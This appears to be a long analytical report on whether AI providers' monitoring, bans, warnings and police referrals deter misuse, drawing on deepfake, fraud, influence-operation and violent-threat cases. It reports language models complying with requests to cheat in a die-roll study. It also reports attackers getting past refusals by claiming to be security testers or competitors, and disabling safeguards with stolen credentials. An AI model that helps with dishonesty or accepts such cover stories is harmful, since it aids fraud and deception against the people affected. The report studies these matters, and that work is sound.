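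There seems to be no published trial of deterrent messages on people about to use a deepfake tool. In *Think Twice Before You Search*, Rao and Thakur studied message designs for people who search for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, but searching for an existing image differs from making one of a colleague. The nearest substitute is still the honeypot trial by Prichard and colleagues, in which men were about to upload a real picture of a woman. Nudify apps have little incentive to test deterrent messages, but a search engine could do so by showing warnings to a random half of the people who search for these apps.

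### Handing the dishonest part to a machine

One of the Australian makers said his fake picture "kind of generates itself". Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* reports that men in the study shifted blame from themselves to how easy the images were to make with AI. They may have felt less responsible because AI did the work, or they may have looked for an excuse afterwards.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine. In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned 1 to 6 US cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways. A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost the same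 as those who delegated in the first.

| How the rolls were reported | People who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The person reported each roll | 95% |
| The person told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| The person chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| The person set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when they gave vaguer instructions. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to moral cost, the discomfort of seeing yourself, or having others see you, as dishonest. A vague instruction, such as turning a dial towards profit, lets someone avoid telling a lie or asking for one.

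Fear of a penalty can't easily explain the results, because pay depended only on the reported number. Fear of looking bad to the researchers might explain the results with the dial, which leaves a person's intentions unclear. But it doesn't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, since an instruction to report a 6 after every roll plainly records intent and is at least as incriminating as a false report. This suggests that delegation makes people feel less responsible, separately from any change in perceived risk. It isn't proof, because writing one dishonest rule may also be less tiresome than lying repeatedly. A better test would vary both the way people delegate and the chance of an audit with a fine.

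If delegation does lower moral cost, misuse can rise even if the risk of detection stays the same. Suppose the man with the colleague's photograph, for whom the act had a net value of 40 in the first example, also feels a moral cost of 50. The act is then worth −10 to him, and he refrains. If the tool makes him feel less responsible and cuts that cost to 20, the act is worth 20. His perceived detection risk would have to triple, from 0.05 to 0.15, to cancel the gain.

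The effect may be smaller with ordinary chatbots, because people have to put their requests into words. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as in the explicit-rule condition. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Giving an AI agent a vague goal, such as raising sales by the end of the month, is more like setting the dial.

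The models were also much more likely than human helpers to comply when asked to cheat fully. Many of the human helpers refused, although they would have earned more by complying, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. These models are now old, and safeguards aren't mainly aimed at requests to fake die rolls for pennies. Adding a reminder about honesty reduced compliance but usually didn't end it. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the person's instructions, worked best, but a provider would have to write a separate ban for every task.

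## What AI providers' bans, referrals and product changes show

Participants in the die-roll experiments risked nothing by asking a machine to cheat. People who misuse a commercial chatbot can lose their account and occasionally have to deal with the police, and the cases companies publish show how some of them reacted. These cases are a skewed sample because companies choose to write about operations that are large, political or unusual. As a result, there is a good deal published about state-backed propagandists and fraud gangs, and almost nothing about people who gave up after one refusal.

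### Banned groups that carried on

In October 2024 OpenAI exposed Stop News, a Russian influence operation with websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK. A year later it banned new accounts used to try to continue the operation, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). The operator seems to have been a marketing company, which also used ChatGPT to write adverts for unlicensed online gambling.

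The operation did change its methods. The first version used an unusual number of AI-generated images, while the returning accounts mostly asked for text. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, also found that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The operators may have realised that their images made them easy to recognise, which would be restrictive deterrence. But they also turned to video, and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. That looks more like displacement, or a marketing firm following a trend. We can't tell which explanation is right without the operators' own account of why they switched.

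Lack of appeal probably limited Stop News more than the ban or fear of another one did. By August 2025, its main X account for Africa had 172 followers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The refusal did little to hinder the wider programme, which had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own machines. More surprisingly, the user kept sharing reports on secret work with OpenAI after the refusal. Someone who took the refusal as a sign of being watched would hardly have done that.

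OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) that it had banned two more groups. One came from Russia, secretly controlled a research centre in Latin America and worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material.

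*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The ban therefore took away help with office tasks more than a means of producing propaganda. OpenAI still placed the operation in Category 5 on its scale of how far such campaigns spread, the highest level it has disrupted so far. It now places Stop News in Category 2.

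The second group, from Iran, used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI shared information on both groups with the authorities. The company published its account at about the time of the bans, so the account can't show whether either group came back.

The country block is an example of friction that barely slows an organised group, since a VPN that gets around it costs only a few dollars a month. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the Russian operators banned in August 2026 for promoting a think tank in Israel had used VPNs too. Russian users need a VPN just to get in, so using one is not evidence that they feared being caught, even though it also hides their location.

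### Careless users and cover stories

Some fraudsters reveal their fraud to the provider. In the network behind the fake Indonesian dating service, a few users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Others generated daily reports that assigned each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract in a last payment. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-based accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports discussing operational security, the precautions that keep an operation hidden.

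These people either forgot that the provider might be watching or didn't much mind losing the account. But OpenAI learned so much about them because they were careless. Operators who hide their purpose well are less likely to appear in a threat report, so the reports probably make misusers seem less afraid of being caught than they are.

After a refusal, some people try a cover story. Google reported in November 2025 that its Gemini model had refused a China-linked hacker, who then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition and got help. In the same month, Anthropic described Chinese state-backed hackers who told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Inventing a story takes a little time, so the refusals made misuse slightly harder. It is harder to tell whether they made people afraid of being caught, because a lie that fools the model could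 also be meant for a human reviewer.

Other misusers switch to another tool, or split their work among several from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups it bans increasingly seem to use more than one company's models. A provider that stops receiving a forbidden request may therefore have stopped only one step of the work.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

A lawsuit can affect people who don't mind being banned. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using stolen customer credentials to get into its AI service, disabling some of the safeguards and selling access to others. It said the buyers made harmful pictures, including fake intimate images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme. In February 2025 the company named four of the defendants, who lived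 in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

After Microsoft sued, it saw members of the group speculate in their chat channels about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several people wrote to the lawyers to blame others in the group. This is better evidence of fear than anything in the ban reports. Unlike a ban, a court case threatens to identify the user, and these sellers plainly cared about that.

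Their reaction doesn't show how much misuse the lawsuit prevented. Microsoft had also cut off the stolen credentials and strengthened its safeguards, so the sellers would have lost business even if none had been afraid. Their customers may have found another seller.

### Why ban counts don't measure deterrence

Anthropic's 1.45 million bans in half a year could reflect widespread misuse, very effective policing, both or neither. The number of bans depends on how many people misuse the service, what share of them the provider catches and how often banned people return. The following invented figures show how easily the count can mislead.

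| Situation | People misusing the service | Share caught | Bans in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Monitoring improves, nobody is deterred | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Monitoring improves, half the misusers quit | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 |
| Monitoring stays the same, everyone caught returns once and loses a second account | 10,000 | 20% | 4,000 |

In the third row, better monitoring halves the number of misusers, but the provider bans as many people as before. In the fourth, monitoring deters nobody, and the number of bans doubles because the same people keep coming back.

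Banned users who return with new accounts can greatly inflate the number of bans. In February 2026 Anthropic described resellers who ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once in a single network and replaced those that it banned. Banning the whole network would add more than 20,000 to a provider's total but might not deter anyone. Ban counts also miss people who are deterred before they do anything, such as a man who thinks about making a deepfake but closes the page when he remembers that the company knows his name.

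In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Without knowing how much misuse there is, we can't calculate what share of it providers' bans cover, or whether that share is growing.

### Warning, suspension and removal

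According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026), ChatGPT may first warn users who ask for CSAM, and OpenAI may then suspend them temporarily or, after repeated violations, remove them permanently. US law also requires online companies to report apparent CSAM that they find to a national clearing house, which passes reports to the police. Users could therefore face a much heavier penalty than losing an account, though they may not know that.

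The first warning differs from the ones in the honeypot trials because it concerns something the user has already asked for, on an account the company can often connect to a name, a phone number or a card. It should therefore raise perceived detection risk more than a general notice does. But it also shows the user that the first detected request went unpunished, and a user who expected the company to call the police at once could even feel relieved. In the formula from the first section, a warning may raise p while lowering S, and its net effect depends on which belief changes more.

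Suspension also makes misuse less convenient. A user who can't log in for a week has to wait or open another account, and may lose interest. If warned users ask for CSAM less often afterwards, the reason could be fear, shame, a lost account or more careful wording. A company could learn more by comparing warned users with similar users whose requests it only refused, although few people would want it to withhold warnings about CSAM for the sake of an experiment.

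### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, though other reports give 25 injured. Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026) reports that it was Canada's deadliest school shooting in almost four decades and that the attacker had consulted a chatbot for months beforehand.

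OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, over conversations about gun violence. Employees considered alerting the police, the Wall Street Journal reported, but the company decided the case didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent threat. After the shooting, OpenAI found that the attacker had opened a second account.

The second account is the clearest evidence in the case of how a misuser responded to enforcement. The attacker learned from the first ban that OpenAI had noticed, but the only consequence was having to sign up again. People who are banned and face no further consequence learn that getting caught does them little harm. Even a police visit might not have frightened this attacker, who died by suicide at the scene, since someone who expects to die has little reason to fear punishment. A referral could still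 have prevented the shooting if the police had intervened, for example by taking away weapons. That would have been incapacitation, in the sense that Becker used for prison, and not evidence of deterrence.

Other attackers left similar records. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade law enforcement. He evidently didn't consider that the chatbot's maker could see his questions, or no longer cared. A 16-year-old in Finland spent months working on a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before he stabbed three classmates.

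OpenAI changed its rules within weeks of the Canadian shooting. It told the Canadian government that it would now refer some cases even if the user hadn't discussed a target, means and time for the violence. It said it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account under the new rules. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

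These changes raise the actual chance that a violent user will come into contact with the police. The perceived chance may also have changed, because newspapers around the world covered the case. They reported that OpenAI reads alarming conversations and will call the police sooner than it used to, but also that it had read the ones in this case and only closed an account.

### Anthropic's referrals in San Francisco and Florida

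Later that year Anthropic reported two users who, unlike the attacker in Canada, hadn't hurt anyone. Brinsa (2026) describes both cases in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. On a Friday in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking. The police had not arrested him by 4 September.

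The Florida case moved faster. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a 30-year-old woman told Claude she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. About 20 hours later she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and court records show a felony charge filed on 30 September (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). The charge carries up to 15 years in prison (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*).

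This penalty was unusually swift by the standards of deterrence research. She was charged four days after the first message, whereas the Australian student prosecuted over deepfakes was still awaiting sentence more than a year and a half after his last offence.

She didn't know of the threat of a penalty, so it couldn't deter her. She told investigators that she used AI like a diary, so she must have thought there was almost no chance of being detected. The San Francisco man probably didn't expect a police report either, if he was joking. Both cases show people who didn't realise there was a danger, rather than people who weighed it and went ahead anyway. This is what one would expect if most users have never read a provider's privacy policy.

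The county sheriff used the arrest to warn the public. "Users need to understand that you are never truly anonymous," he said. News of an arrest can reach far more people than the arrest itself, and the British police hoped for similar reach when they announced their fake booters. But there seem to be no data on whether users changed what they typed after reading about the Florida arrest.

### What other users could learn from the referrals

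A user who followed these cases closely would learn that companies can connect a conversation to a person, that human reviewers sometimes read conversations, and that the referrals concerned threats to life. Anthropic says it waits for legal process except in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death, though its privacy policy also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property. A fraudster or a man making a deepfake of a colleague could reasonably conclude that his chance of a referral had barely changed.

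In the Dunedin study, people who thought one crime was risky tended to think the others were too, so news of an arrest over a threat might frighten some people who make deepfakes. It might also frighten people who do nothing wrong, such as someone who uses a chatbot as a diary.

Even an attentive user would struggle to estimate the chance of a referral. Brinsa counts two referrals by Anthropic in six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article whose headline called the Florida case at least the third such conversation to reach police since August, a count that may include other companies' referrals. These are only the cases that reporters found, and police who visit someone and take no further action have little reason to announce it. The risk may therefore not be negligible, even though two or three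 referrals are very few compared with 1.45 million bans in six months.

Providers' published rules don't help much in judging whether fear of being caught reduces misuse. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, February 2026) argues that developers struggle to put their claims of responsibility into practice, partly because accountability is spread among executives and system designers. In November, the same researchers published *AI Accomplices?* for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The paper examines how Anthropic, Baidu and Meta approach violent content, based on the companies' websites.

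A careful user would also have to look at Anthropic's policies, which Brinsa, who discusses the paper, found frustrating. He writes that they state what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or what threshold applies.

A user who doesn't know the threshold may stay well clear of it, or may assume that nobody is looking, as the woman in Florida apparently did.

In early December 2026, a coalition of state and local prosecutors asked AI companies to expand safeguards against using their services to plan gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

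### The Grok image episode

The clearest evidence on friction comes from X's chatbot, Grok. In late December 2025, X let users alter any picture on the network with a click or a short public reply. Users soon found that Grok would edit photos of real women to show them in bikinis or less. The edits were free, took a few seconds, and appeared under the woman's own post.

The New York Times counted about 312,000 images from Grok's account in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its estimate used a broader definition and a sample of 20,000 images. Some pictures showed invented people or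 the users themselves, so neither the newspaper's estimate nor the Center's gives the number of victims or of people who acted without consent.

X's owner, Elon Musk, first threatened users, writing on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Sexualised images continued to appear in large numbers, and one researcher counted about 6,700 an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. On the night of 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers, and the New York Times reported that the number of images then fell significantly. About a week later X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

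So there was no obvious fall after a threat that came without a new obstacle, but there was a large fall after an obstacle was added. We would expect this if most users were only amusing themselves. Suppose such a user values the picture at 5, in the arbitrary units used earlier, and has a 90% chance of getting it. The effort subtracts 0.5, and he sees a 1% chance of a penalty that would subtract 20. The act is then worth 3.8 to him. If the threat doubles his perceived risk, the act is still worth 3.6. If he instead has to buy a subscription whose price matters to him as much as a loss of 8, the act is worth −4.2, and he stops. The man in the first section, who valued the deepfake at 40, would pay and carry on.

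The comparison is imperfect because Musk's threat covered only illegal content, and many users may have thought, often correctly, that a bikini picture of an adult was legal where they lived. Musk had also shared a picture of himself in a bikini, which would not have strengthened the warning. A serious threat, backed by visible bans, might have worked much better.

The subscription also raised the risk of being caught, because subscribers have to give payment details. Some users may have stopped because they didn't want their name attached to the picture. The same card payment both charges and identifies the user, so the two effects are hard to separate. Users may also have tired of the joke by 8 January, or found it embarrassing after the press coverage and the anger of several governments. But I would attribute most of the sudden fall to the charge itself, because a fashion rarely collapses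 on the night a company introduces a charge.

The number of images posted by Grok's public account also doesn't show whether people moved to making them elsewhere. At first, people who didn't pay could still use Grok's separate app and website, where nobody else saw the result. When Reuters reporters tested Grok in late January with pictures of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts, although they told it that the person hadn't agreed. The limits clearly reduced public harassment on X, but how many images people kept making in private is unknown.

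### Site closures and deepfake prosecutions

MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025. A notice on the site attributed the closure to data loss and the permanent withdrawal of a service provider. This appears to be friction, like a booter's loss of PayPal. But journalists had been investigating who ran the site and named a key figure within days of the closure, so its operators may also have feared being identified.

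The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in the United States about two weeks after the closure, so the study of three other deepfake sites, described in the first section, couldn't separate the effects of the two events.

The act's two start dates offer a better way to separate the effect of fear from that of removing images. Publishing a sexual deepfake without consent became a federal crime immediately, but platforms had until May 2026 to set up a procedure for removing such images within 48 hours of a request. The criminal ban works through fear of prosecution, while the removal rule makes the images less rewarding to post, whether or not anyone is afraid. If output fell in the first year, fear would be the more likely explanation, and if it fell only after May 2026, removal would be. Researchers would need to allow for makers who keep their images in private groups, as one of the Australian interviewees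 did, because neither the police nor the platforms can easily see those images.

Few cases have reached the courts, and the best-documented one shows that a legal threat from another country may do little to deter misuse. When Australia's online safety regulator ordered a man to take down deepfakes of Australian women that he had posted on MrDeepFakes, he replied that the order meant nothing to him because he didn't live in Australia. He faced little risk while he stayed abroad, but he later travelled to Australia, and in September 2025 a federal court fined him A$343,500.

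## What the evidence implies for provider monitoring

An AI provider can't fine or jail people, but it decides what they see after a forbidden request, how soon it acts against them, how hard it is to replace a closed account, and when to call the police. The table rates the evidence for six such choices. "Supported" means researchers measured the effect on people fairly similar to AI misusers. "Inferred" means the case rests on findings about other people or other measures, and "untested" means nobody seems to have measured the effect.

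| Choice | Evidence | Should move | Probably won't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn at the moment of the request | Supported | Impulsive individuals | Fraud groups, state-backed teams |
| Close accounts in batches instead of at once | Untested | Organised groups that study each ban | Impulsive individuals |
| Publish enforcement figures | Untested | People who think nobody is looking | People who have often got away with it |
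| Make accounts costly to replace | Supported as friction, inferred as deterrence | Impulsive individuals, small-time fraudsters | State-backed teams, buyers of resold accounts |
| Escalate by steps | Inferred | People who value their account | People with throwaway accounts |
| Refer to the police | Inferred | Identifiable people with a lot to lose | State-backed teams, fraudsters abroad |

### What a warning can truthfully say

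The case for warnings is strongest for casual misusers, since an on-screen message turned away a substantial minority of the young men in the honeypot trials. Some of that effect came from the interruption itself, so a provider's warnings would probably deter even some people who don't believe them.

A man making a deepfake of a colleague may not know how traceable he is. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, only 25% of respondents realised that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it benefits from worrying people, but the sample was reasonably large. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) reports that 1,944 American adults were questioned in June. If the 25% figure is roughly right, a provider could raise perceived detection risk without reporting any more users. It could truthfully tell the man that it has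 kept his request and his account details, and that the police can demand both if his colleague complains.

Acting silently can also upset customers a provider presumably wants to keep, if they find out. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, describes a user who felt "humiliated" when she discovered that hidden software was monitoring intimate conversations.

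### Closing accounts at once or in batches

A provider that bans people in batches delays its bans and closes many accounts on the same day. Someone banned two weeks after a request, along with hundreds of others, will find it much harder to guess which request caused the ban than someone banned within seconds. Closing a whole network at once also gives its operators no early sign that the provider has found them.

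Delaying account closures lets misusers carry on. If a provider closes accounts in batches every 30 days, a misuser it has already caught keeps the account for 15 days on average. An impulsive person who spent ten minutes making a harmful picture will probably have forgotten it by then, and if Entorf is right about impatience, a penalty that far off would have had little effect on his decision to make it. But the failed replications of Hawaii's probation programme are a reason not to expect much from speed alone. The sensible compromise is to block every harmful request immediately and delay closing an account only when an organised group is behind it and the wait doesn't expose more victims.

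### Whether to publish enforcement figures

Official arrest rates hardly affect what people believe about their own risk, so a table of bans on a company's website probably won't either. Users can't work out their chance of being caught from a total such as Anthropic's 1.45 million bans.

Publishing an accurate detection rate could even backfire. A user who assumes that the provider catches half of all forbidden requests would probably be less afraid after reading that it catches 5%. Reports of particular cases seem more promising, because they show that the provider is monitoring without revealing the detection rate. News of these cases may also spread among users, as it seems to among content creators.

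The better argument for publishing is accountability. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites the researcher Christakis, who found that AI companies mostly don't disclose their criteria for police referrals, how many referrals they make or how often those referrals are wrong. Lawful users and researchers would learn a good deal from the number of bans that a company reversed on appeal, and publishing it would give offenders almost no useful information.

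### Identity checks, payment checks and escalation

A verified card or identity document makes a closed account more expensive to replace and its owner easier to find. How much the added expense deters people depends heavily on how often the provider catches them. In the first section's example, an act worth 50 before any penalty was still worth 30 if detection was certain and a new account cost 20. If an identity check raises the cost of a new account to 60, the act is worth −10 when detection is certain, and the man stops. But if he thinks the chance of detection is only 5%, the expected cost of replacing the account is just 3, and he carries on.

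Making accounts harder to get is a poor substitute for detecting misuse. State-backed teams can obtain the documents needed to pass an identity check, and people who buy resold accounts skip it. The check may still stop people unwilling to make the effort, as the subscription requirement for Grok's images and the loss of PayPal for booters apparently did.

Identity checks also burden lawful users. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, some participants protected their privacy by choosing a service that needed no account. Checking every user's identity would remove that option. A provider could instead ask for identification only after a serious violation, or before someone uses the features most open to abuse, such as editing photographs of real people. Nobody seems to have tested either approach.

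Escalating from a warning to a suspension to a ban protects people flagged by mistake, because they lose little at first. But it also lets every misuser offend once per account without losing access. The New Jersey probationers who paid what they owed had received a formal notice backed by a credible threat of jail, which suggests that a warning should name the next step and that the provider should take that step if the misuse continues. Someone who opens a new account each evening never gets past the warning, so a provider has reason to use fewer steps for accounts with no history. A first warning is too mild for CSAM or a threat to someone's life.

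### How risk adds up over attempts

Suppose a provider detects each forbidden request with a probability of 5%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of detecting someone at least once in n attempts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The risk comes to 64% for 20 attempts and 23% for 5, so a cautious user who makes a quarter as many requests faces a bit more than a third of the risk. Someone who gets the one picture they want on the first try faces a 5% risk.

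When misusers send fewer requests to avoid being caught, the benefit depends on the type of harm. A fraudster who cuts his requests from 20 to 5 may spare fifteen victims. But a man who needs only one convincing deepfake of a colleague does as much damage with one request as with twenty, and monitoring that relies on repeated requests will usually miss him. For that kind of misuse, the provider has to refuse the request or use a warning to convince him that the risk of being caught is higher than 5%.

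Better detection proportionally increases the chance of catching cautious users, who make fewer attempts, more than it does for frequent users. Raising the detection rate from 5% to 10% per attempt increases the chance of catching someone from 23% to 41% over 5 attempts, and from 64% to 88% over 20.

The formula overstates the chance of detection because attempts are rarely independent. A detector that misses one person's first request may miss the next nineteen for the same reason. In the extreme case, it always catches one misuser in 20 and never catches the rest. The average detection rate per request is still 5%, but the chance of catching any given person also stays at 5%, however many requests he makes. Before advertising a 64% risk of being caught, a provider would need to check its records for how often the same people repeatedly go undetected.

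### Why most flags are wrong

Monitoring also flags innocent users. A service might have 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are misusers, and a detector that flags 80% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The detector would then flag 800 misusers and about 10,000 innocent users.

| | Misusers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 800 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,989,001 |

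Only 800 of the 10,799 flags, or about 7%, are correct. A provider that automatically banned everyone flagged would punish twelve or thirteen lawful users for each misuser.

Wrongful bans would hardly weaken deterrence, because a lawful user's chance of a penalty would still be only 0.1%, compared with 80% for a misuser. The objection to automatic bans is that they would penalize about 10,000 lawful users, some of whom depend on their accounts for work.

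Human review makes the list more accurate but leaves errors. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 95% of the cases they read, for both misusers and lawful users. They would confirm 760 of the 800 misusers and about 500 of the lawful users, so 40% of the people they confirmed would be lawful users. A second, fully independent review would cut the lawful users to about 25 and leave 722 misusers. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes as their colleagues, so the second review would help less than this. At five minutes a case, the first round alone would take 900 hours.

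A second flag on the same account isn't independent evidence of misuse. A novelist who writes about poisonings will trigger the detector repeatedly, so a rule that bans accounts after three flags would ban her sooner than most criminals.

Providers should therefore match the severity of their response to the quality of the evidence. They can automate refusals and warnings, since a lawful user who gets one by mistake loses only a few seconds and perhaps some goodwill toward the provider. A person should read the conversation before the provider imposes a suspension that cuts a user off from their work, and users who are permanently banned should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

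An alarm is more likely to be correct when the misuse is more common. If 1% of the 10 million users were misusers, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Automatic penalties are therefore easier to defend for widespread, easily recognised misuse than for something as rare as planning a massacre, where almost every alarm will be false.

### Referring users to the police

A false alarm does most harm when the company reports the user to the police. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI to find out when each company may report a private conversation without a government request. Only OpenAI limited referrals to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and only OpenAI said that humans make the decision. None of the six disclosed which specific facts decide whether it reports a conversation, or whether it tells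 users afterwards. The judgments involved some interpretation, since all three evaluators agreed on only 41 of 48 points. Public documents also don't show what a company does in practice.

Cheon and colleagues want referral to remain a narrow exception. It would require a risk of serious harm to someone's life or physical safety, a human review, and published criteria. A risk to property alone would not be enough. They would normally also expect the harm to be imminent and the target identifiable, though a company could report concrete preparations for an attack without knowing the date.

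Under such rules, a provider would almost never report a fraudster or a man making deepfakes, so the threat of referral can't deter them much. The framework protects lawful users but gives up the heaviest penalty for the most common kinds of misuse. That seems acceptable, because the police can still get records by legal process once a victim complains, and providers can say so in their warnings. CSAM is a separate matter because US law already requires providers to report it.

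Among people who do make threats, referral should deter those with a job, a family and a fixed address, provided they know about it. The Florida woman didn't know about it. Referral won't deter someone who expects to die in the attack, though it may still stop him.

More referrals could also make each one less of a deterrent. Cheon and colleagues cite a study by Grossman and others that found poor-quality reports and overloaded police in the American system for reporting CSAM. If officers can't follow up on most reports, people who get reported will learn that little happens.

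### Visible monitoring or discretion

Monitoring can deter only people who know about it, which is the argument for making it visible. Many misusers hardly try to hide, including most booter customers and the people who publicly asked Grok to undress women in images. A provider can easily tell such people how traceable they are.

A provider that doesn't confront users about misuse can keep learning from what they do. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Japan's prime minister because a user kept uploading reports after the model had refused to help him. A stern message might have led him to switch to one of the models his organisation ran on its own machines, where OpenAI couldn't have seen his activity. Warnings can also teach offenders to be careful. The forum users who ran social media bots already slowed down to protect their accounts, and detailed explanations of each ban would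 help such people avoid the next one.

These arguments mostly concern different people. A provider learns little from quietly watching a man make fake nudes of his colleague, and a warning might well stop him. A warning won't stop a state-backed team, but watching its accounts can reveal fake identities, targets and methods that other companies and governments can act on. This suggests that providers should normally warn users openly, and watch without warning only when a human reviewer approves it for an organised group.

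Fraud rings are the hard case because they work like state-backed teams, but more victims may lose their savings with each week that a provider quietly observes them. That observation therefore needs a deadline. Providers will also sometimes misjudge who they are dealing with, since a lone teenager and a hired operator can send the same first request.

A provider can be open about monitoring without explaining how its detectors work. Cheon and colleagues argue that companies should publish the facts that determine whether they make a referral, such as a target, means and preparation, but may keep the detection algorithm secret. Publishing those facts may help offenders a little by showing them where the limits are, but it also informs lawful users.

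### What monitoring costs lawful users

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear being watched. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, revealed mass internet surveillance.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used an interrupted time series to study monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics that the US Department of Homeland Security linked to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb". The articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Views dropped by about a third immediately after the revelations. The drop was 24% without the article on Hamas, whose readership rose sharply during two wars in Gaza. Views of these articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the revelations and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

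Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% at the same time, so some of the drop had nothing to do with terrorism. The general decline leaves roughly 9 points unexplained. Penney thought comparisons with related but less sensitive articles, such as those on infrastructure, strengthened his conclusion.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's care but pointed out that he counted only desktop views, which mobile views were gradually replacing. Penney describes his figures for Wikipedia as a whole as covering all platforms, so the two series may not be comparable. A gradual move to phones could explain much of the long decline, but it does not easily explain a sudden drop in one month.

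His survey evidence is weaker than he suggests. He asked 415 internet users how likely they were to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62, below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

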